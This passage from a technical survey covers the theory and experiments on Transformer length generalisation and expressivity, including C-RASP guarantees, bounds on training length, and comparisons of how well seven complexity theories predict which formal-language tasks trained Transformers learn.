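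The measure of simplicity adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits per weight, the size of the weights and a few similar quantities, but not the width of the network. It also penalizes attention that depends only on how far apart two positions are, because such attention could link distant positions that never occurred together in training. The theorem covers causally masked Transformers with one learned vector per position or no positional encoding. Like those of Jiang and colleagues, these Transformers multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the length and may use step functions.

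Suppose one fixed algorithm of this kind computes the target at every length. Suppose also that it uses position only to track patterns that repeat with a fixed period, such as odd and even positions, or to refer to positions within a fixed distance, such as the previous symbol. Then, once the training inputs are long enough, every network the learner picks is correct on its whole context, which is twice as long as those inputs.

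The proof uses a counting argument. The target's own algorithm has some finite complexity, so the learner never needs to pick one that is much more complex. Only finitely many algorithms fall within that limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and once the training strings are longer than all of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

Every C-RASP program meets the condition, even if it uses the two kinds of positional information, so the theorem guarantees generalisation for majority, Dyck-1 and $a^nb^nc^n$. It covers the strings with an even number of *a*'s and no other letters only because a program may check whether a position is odd or even. No such program exists for parity over strings that also contain *b*'s.

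Copying arbitrary strings falls outside the guarantee for a reason similar to the one that rules out palindromes in C-RASP. In an algorithm of this restricted kind, the first half of a string of length 2*N* can influence the second half through only about *C* log *N* bits, where *C* does not depend on *N*, but copying a random string of *N* zeros and ones requires *N* bits. The learner can still fit each training length, but only by picking more and more complex networks. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is correct at twice the training length, although one could still happen to be.

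Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that none exists for the other four. They then trained ordinary Transformers with a standard optimiser on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models generalised on the languages with programs and failed on those without. The researchers chose the models' settings for good performance on inputs of up to about 100 symbols, which made the test slightly easier. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division between languages inside and outside C-RASP, in experiments with training lengths of up to 200 and test lengths of up to 500.

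### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but doesn't give its value. Izzo, Nichani and Lee proved the first explicit bounds, for special kinds of Transformers with one or two layers, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that majority doesn't require long training strings if the learner considers only C-RASP programs without nested counts. The length needed is at most quadratic in the largest constant in the programs.

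*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable function of a C-RASP program's size bounds the training length needed to generalize to longer inputs, even for programs that nest their counts only two deep. The proof uses Matiyasevich's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

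A C-RASP program cannot multiply two counts, but it can check a multiplication if the string spells it out. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is

```
xx  zzyZZY  zzyZZY  zzyZZY
```

with two *x*'s, three *y*'s and six *z*'s. At every *y*, the program checks that the *z*'s outnumber the *Z*'s by the number of *x*'s, and at every *Y* that there are equally many *z*'s and *Z*'s. It also checks that the letters come in the right order. These are all linear comparisons. In this way, for every polynomial equation there is a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If one could compute a sufficient training length from the program's size, one could test all strings up to that length to see whether the program accepts any of them. This would decide whether the equation has a solution, which is impossible.

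Transformers with fixed precision do have a computable bound on the string length needed to tell them apart, but it is exponential in the number of bits, the width and the number of layers. Yang and colleagues show that some targets require strings of exponential length. A one-layer network with *p* bits of precision can recognise the strings with at least $2^p$ *a*'s. With 16 bits, no training string shorter than 65,536 symbols can distinguish this network from one that rejects everything.

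Typical targets are less extreme, and real training sets contain only a sample of the possible strings. Henry and colleagues therefore asked how the number and length of random training strings trade off. Li and Cotterell showed that a Transformer with fixed precision behaves like a finite automaton that never returns to a state it has left. An automaton of the same kind can compare a trained network with its target. If *C* is the largest number of state changes this second automaton can make, a trained network that differs from its target on some string also differs from it on a string of at most *C* symbols.

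A random string of exactly *C* symbols may be very unlikely to make all those changes. Suppose the alphabet has two letters, *C* is 10, and at each stage only one letter leads to the next state. A string of 10 random letters makes all ten changes with probability 1/1,024, and a string of 20 does so with probability 0.59. In Henry and colleagues' bound, the required number of strings is inversely proportional to this probability, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings by a factor of about 600 and the total number of training symbols by a factor of about 300. Doubling it again, to 40, cuts the number of strings by a factor of only 1.7, so the total number of symbols goes up.

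In experiments with ordinary training, longer strings also greatly reduced the number of examples needed, and more complex targets needed both more and longer strings. The size of the trained network had little effect. The bounds are too loose to give a usable estimate for a real model, because they contain constants that depend on how many different values a number format can represent.

A larger model doesn't necessarily make up for short training inputs. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers, however, was enough for adding 60-digit ones.

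### What an idealised learner leaves out

Huang and colleagues' learner sees every string up to a given length. For two letters and lengths up to 50, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings, while a real training set might contain a few million. The learner also finds the simplest network that fits them without having to search. Gradient descent starts from random weights, takes small steps, stops wherever training ends and does not minimise this particular measure of simplicity. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep the penalty on positional attention small in wide networks, but they list the behaviour of gradient descent and the sampling of training data as open problems.

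A variant of the hidden-subset problem shows that the difference between the idealised learner and gradient training matters. Let the label at each position be the parity of the symbols at 10 places among the latest 100, chosen secretly and kept the same throughout. A C-RASP program can look up these symbols, because they are within a fixed distance, and combine them with "and", "or" and "not", so the theorem guarantees that the idealised learner generalises to longer strings. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10 places, and the gradient contains as little information about the right choice as in the original problem.

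Yang and colleagues point out that negative results for the idealised learner also apply to gradient descent. If two different targets both fit the data up to some length, gradient descent cannot reliably find the correct one, though it may do so if its inductive bias favours that target. Their result rules out a general guarantee that training will succeed, but it doesn't predict that training will fail on a particular language.

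### Why expressivity still matters

An impossibility proof about expressivity is stronger because it covers every setting of the weights. For example, a Transformer without a mask or positional encodings cannot recognise parity, even with more data, a better optimiser or intermediate labels. Recognising it with such a model requires a change to the architecture or the input, and the proof shows which changes could help, such as adding a marker token to every input.

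An impossibility proof applies only under its assumptions. For example, Hahn's exact impossibility result for parity does not cover softmax attention. Most impossibility theorems also concern correctness at every input length, so a network that must fail at some length may still be correct at all the lengths that occur in practice.

If a theorem shows that an architecture can express a task at the precision and lengths in question, a trained model's failure at that task must come from the data or the training. It therefore makes more sense to try longer training strings than a new architecture to fix the failures of Li and Cotterell's models on $a^nb^n$.

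## How well the theorems predict what trained Transformers do

An expressivity theorem predicts the outcome of training only if we assume that training finds suitable weights whenever they exist. Since 2022, several groups have tested this assumption by training many networks on tasks that a theory classifies as possible or impossible.

### Shortcuts that work at one length

A finite automaton takes one step per symbol, while a Transformer has only a few layers for the whole input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a few layers are enough. They treat each symbol as a function from states to states. In parity, a 1 swaps "even" and "odd", and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. One layer can combine the functions of neighbouring symbols in pairs, the next can combine the pairs, and seven rounds cover 100 symbols. For many automata, the number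 of layers does not depend on the length. Parity needs only one, because attention can count the 1s and a feed-forward layer can convert the count to odd or even. However, that feed-forward layer has to grow with the length, so the construction gives a family of models, with larger models for longer inputs.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols labelled with the automaton's state at every position. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy fell as training went on.

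The networks did much worse on other kinds of input. On parity, accuracy dropped when 1s were rarer or more common than in training, and when sequences were longer. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks count the 1s and look up whether the count is odd, which works only for counts that occurred in training. A million random strings of 100 bits will probably include none with more than 75 1s. Networks that wrote down the state after each symbol and had attention biased towards recent tokens stayed accurate on longer sequences.

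### From the Chomsky hierarchy to C-RASP

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them, from a finite set of states, to a stack, to a limited tape, to an unlimited tape. The researchers trained the networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols, tested them on lengths from 41 to 500, and counted a task as solved if the best run got at least 90% of the output symbols right.

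The hierarchy predicted the results fairly well for recurrent networks with and without an added stack or tape, but not for Transformers. With the best of five positional encodings, Transformers solved two tasks: checking whether the first and last symbols match (96.4%), which a finite automaton can do, and sorting symbols from a small alphabet (91.9%), which belongs to the highest level tested. On parity, near the bottom of the hierarchy, they scored 52.0%, about as well as guessing.

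Later work confirmed the failure on parity but explained it differently. Sorting symbols from a small alphabet requires only counts, which attention supplies by averaging, so C-RASP fits these results better than the hierarchy does. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. One test compares two similar languages, the strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* and those built from *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols behaved very differently on longer strings from the two languages.

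Running counts explain the difference. Let *a* add 1 to a total and *b* subtract 1. In the first language, every block that takes the total to −1 must go on to −2, so whenever the total is back at 0, it must have fallen to −1 and to −2 equally often. A C-RASP program can check this. In the second language, a block may or may not reach 2. To reject *aababb*, a network must track whether the current block has already reached 2, and counts taken over all blocks do not show that.

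Liu and colleagues built their shortcuts from modular counters and memory cells that later symbols can overwrite. C-RASP can express neither, which fits the trained networks' failure on longer inputs. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) discusses Flip Flop, a simple memory task in which a network must report the most recently written bit. Transformers can represent it, but trained ones generalise poorly. State space models, a type of recurrent network, can represent it exactly at every length with two layers.

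### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories on 19 tasks, including majority, parity, binary addition, bracket languages, looking up a symbol by its position and finding paths in graphs. Each theory classifies a task as easy or hard for a Transformer that answers in a single pass. The researchers derived the classification when they found none in the literature.

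They then ran three experiments. First, they trained separate networks at each input size from 8 to 256, where size is the number of bracket pairs for the bracket languages and the number of symbols for most other tasks. Each network had four layers, width 256 and about three million weights, and received between 256 and 65,536 examples. Second, they trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using three model sizes and nine kinds of positional encoding. Third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off.

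A task counted as easy if some network scored at least 90% at the largest size, on a scale where the best constant answer scores zero for most tasks. The table shows how many predictions matched the results. The last row is a baseline that predicts every task is hard.

| Theory | How it models a Transformer | Same size as in training | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | causal mask, hard attention with a single winner | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
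| AC⁰ | circuits of fixed depth with "and", "or" and "not" gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | the same circuits with majority gates added | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | running counts | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Massively parallel computation | computers with unlimited processing power that exchange short messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Bounded attention prefix oracles | a fixed amount of information passes from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
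| Sensitivity | tasks are hard if changing one bit often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| *Every task is hard* | | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that cover every task. TC⁰ and massively parallel computation, which classify 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, did worse in every experiment than a baseline that labels every task "hard". For the pretrained models, no theory beat that baseline.

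Predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. In the experiment with equal training and test sizes, 34 of the theories' 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of their 83 "easy" ones. An "easy" prediction may rest on a construction that training does not find. For theories that give only upper bounds, it means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

### Why the predictions failed

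Majority is hard according to theories based on hard attention with a single winner, but trained Transformers learned it at every size. Some trained on at most 32 bits still solved it at 256 bits.

C-RASP is too weak a model of Transformers on lookup tasks. One-step induction means finding the previous occurrence of the last symbol and returning the symbol that followed it, so the answer for *cdabc* is *d*. C-RASP cannot express this task, but small Transformers learned it, and 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding generalised to size 256. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that for a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter *m*, a single softmax head of width proportional to *m* is enough. The size of a C-RASP program for the same tasks must grow at least in proportion to $2^m/m$, which is about 52,000 for *m* = 20.

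Several theories made the right prediction about parity for the wrong reason. The five networks trained on sets of 65,536 eight-bit strings got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right. A limit on expressivity cannot explain this, because uniform attention and eight ReLU units can compute the parity of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, so each training set contained every string about 256 times.

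Altabaa and colleagues think Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin's sensitivity theory comes closest to the real cause. Flipping any one bit of a string reverses its parity, but in a random string of 100 bits, only about eight, on average, would reverse the majority if flipped alone. Hahn and Rofin showed that high sensitivity makes the good weight settings isolated and the loss around them steep, much like the oscillating loss that Chiang and Cholak found around their solution.

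Training labels also matter. Liu and colleagues' networks learned parity on 100 symbols with a label at every position, whereas Altabaa and colleagues labelled only the final answer. Labelling made the same difference when a network had to determine whether a given link occurred in a list of links. Training failed when the only label was a yes or no at the end. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and labelled each link as a match or not, the same kind of network solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. Because they changed both the order and the labels, the labels may not explain all of the improvement. Frydenlund had likewise found that small changes to training made a seemingly unlearnable graph search learnable.

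None of the seven theories predicts the effect of positional encodings. Networks with rotary encodings learned unrestricted Dyck-1 only up to 64 pairs, even when they were trained and tested at the same size. A network with a start token and no positional encoding, trained on at most 32 pairs, generalised to 256. The C-RASP program for Dyck-1 compiles into this type of network. On one-step induction, by contrast, networks generalised only with relative encodings.

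### How often a pattern occurs in training

Comparisons between tasks can mislead if the training data differ in other ways. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues studied this problem in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (June 2026), using probabilistic automata, which generate strings by choosing transitions at random. One of their automata generates two kinds of strings: those that start with *a* contain only *a*'s, and those that start with *b* contain an odd number of *b*'s. Making the second kind rarer reduces the number of parity examples but also changes the typical length of the strings, so either change could explain why a model then does badly on parity.

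They therefore developed a sampling method that fixes how often a chosen state or symbol occurs in the training data and otherwise follows the automaton's probabilities. They trained LSTMs and Transformers on this data and measured how far the predicted next-symbol probabilities were from the true ones at the chosen state or symbol. For comparison, they trained on ordinary samples, in which the number of occurrences varies by chance.

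In an experiment that directly set how often a symbol occurred, on 97 random automata with 50 states, the error on the symbol fell as the number of occurrences grew. In ordinary samples from the full set of 952 automata, the error first rose as the symbol became more frequent, peaked at about 250 occurrences and then fell. The initial rise appeared because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences happened to be easier to learn.

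More examples did not remove the difference between architectures on parity. As the parity states became more frequent, the Transformers' error levelled off, while the LSTMs' error fell to about a tenth of that. Difficulty also varied between states within a single 40-state automaton, and the hardest state for the Transformer was not the hardest for the LSTM. Frequency and the structure of the automaton therefore both affect learning, although Snæbjarnarson and colleagues do not identify which structural features make a state hard. They also trained each architecture at only one size and do not present the study as a thorough comparison of the two.

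Altabaa and colleagues' comparison may be similarly confounded, because its two tasks differ in their inputs as well as in the function to learn. To balance the answers to "are all bits 1?", they used strings that, at 256 bits, average only 0.7 zeros, while their parity strings average 128.

### Expressible or not, learned or not

Whether a network can express a task depends on its precision and on which inputs are considered, so the table gives these where they matter.

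| | Training succeeded | Training failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Some weights are right on all these inputs** | Majority on up to 256 bits | Parity on 8 bits with only the final answer labelled |
| **No weights are right on all these inputs** | Dyck-2 at every length with fixed precision, learned up to 64 pairs | Counting up from one given number without the residual connection around cross-attention |

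Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal reported the failure at counting in 2020. Their impossibility proof applies even to the short inputs they tested.

The success on Dyck-2 is consistent with the theorem that a softmax Transformer with a fixed number of bits can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can, and so cannot recognise Dyck-2. The theorem means only that every such network fails on some string, which may be far longer than any in the experiment. Strings of up to 64 pairs are nested at most 64 deep, and Yao and colleagues showed that Transformers can handle any fixed limit on depth. A random balanced string of 64 pairs typically reaches a depth of only about 13.

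The networks did not reach the 90% threshold at 128 pairs or more, but this does not confirm the theorem either. Altabaa and colleagues trained a new network at each size, and a limit on precision would probably matter only at much greater lengths. Majority would also move to the lower row if a network had to compute it at every length with fixed precision.

### Seeds, scoring and pretrained models

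Many of the successes come from the best of several runs. Liu and colleagues reported the best of 20, and Delétang and colleagues the best of 10. Altabaa and colleagues classified parity over two or three hidden bits as easy, although at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each size of 64 and above. The network that generalised on Dyck-1 was one of five trained with the same settings, and none of the other 26 combinations of settings produced a network that generalised. The best run is a reasonable measure of whether training can find a solution, but not of how reliably it does so. Failures also depend on the training procedure. Altabaa and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and a different one might have changed some of their classifications.

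Most of the theorems concern accepting or rejecting whole strings, but many experiments test something else. Delétang and colleagues had networks produce an output sequence because there is no general way to generate a sufficient set of invalid strings. For the bracket languages, Altabaa and colleagues asked for all the legal next symbols at every position. Sarrof and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the legal next symbols can also recognise the language, by checking whether each symbol was among those predicted. A proof that a model cannot recognise a language therefore also rules out perfect prediction.

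Training on the two tasks can still give different results. On repetitions of *ab*, Bhattamishra and colleagues' Transformers predicted the next characters perfectly, even on strings longer than those in training, while Li and Cotterell's, which had to accept or reject strings, made many mistakes. Li and Cotterell also used longer test strings, so the difference in task may not be the only cause. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) trained networks directly to accept or reject strings from a variety of languages. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs often did better than Transformers. Adding next-symbol prediction as a second training goal sometimes helped, but no combination of goals was best for every language and architecture.

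Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch on one task, as in the Sudoku and arithmetic-language experiments. Pretrained models behaved differently. Without reasoning, the five that Altabaa and colleagues tested solved only two kinds of task at size 128, checking whether all bits are 1 and finding a link in a list, and small networks had failed on the second. The pretrained models failed on majority, though a three-million-weight network learned it. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenisation, training data and learning many tasks at once partly explain the difference. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128, as one would expect from the theorems about chain of thought. The exceptions were the bracket languages, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks.

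*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) found that some architectural limits survive pretraining. Pretrained models were better at copying and at finding the symbol that follows a given one, but they still struggled on longer inputs when the symbol to look up occurred more than once. Fine-tuning on the missing skill restored the generalisation that theory predicts.
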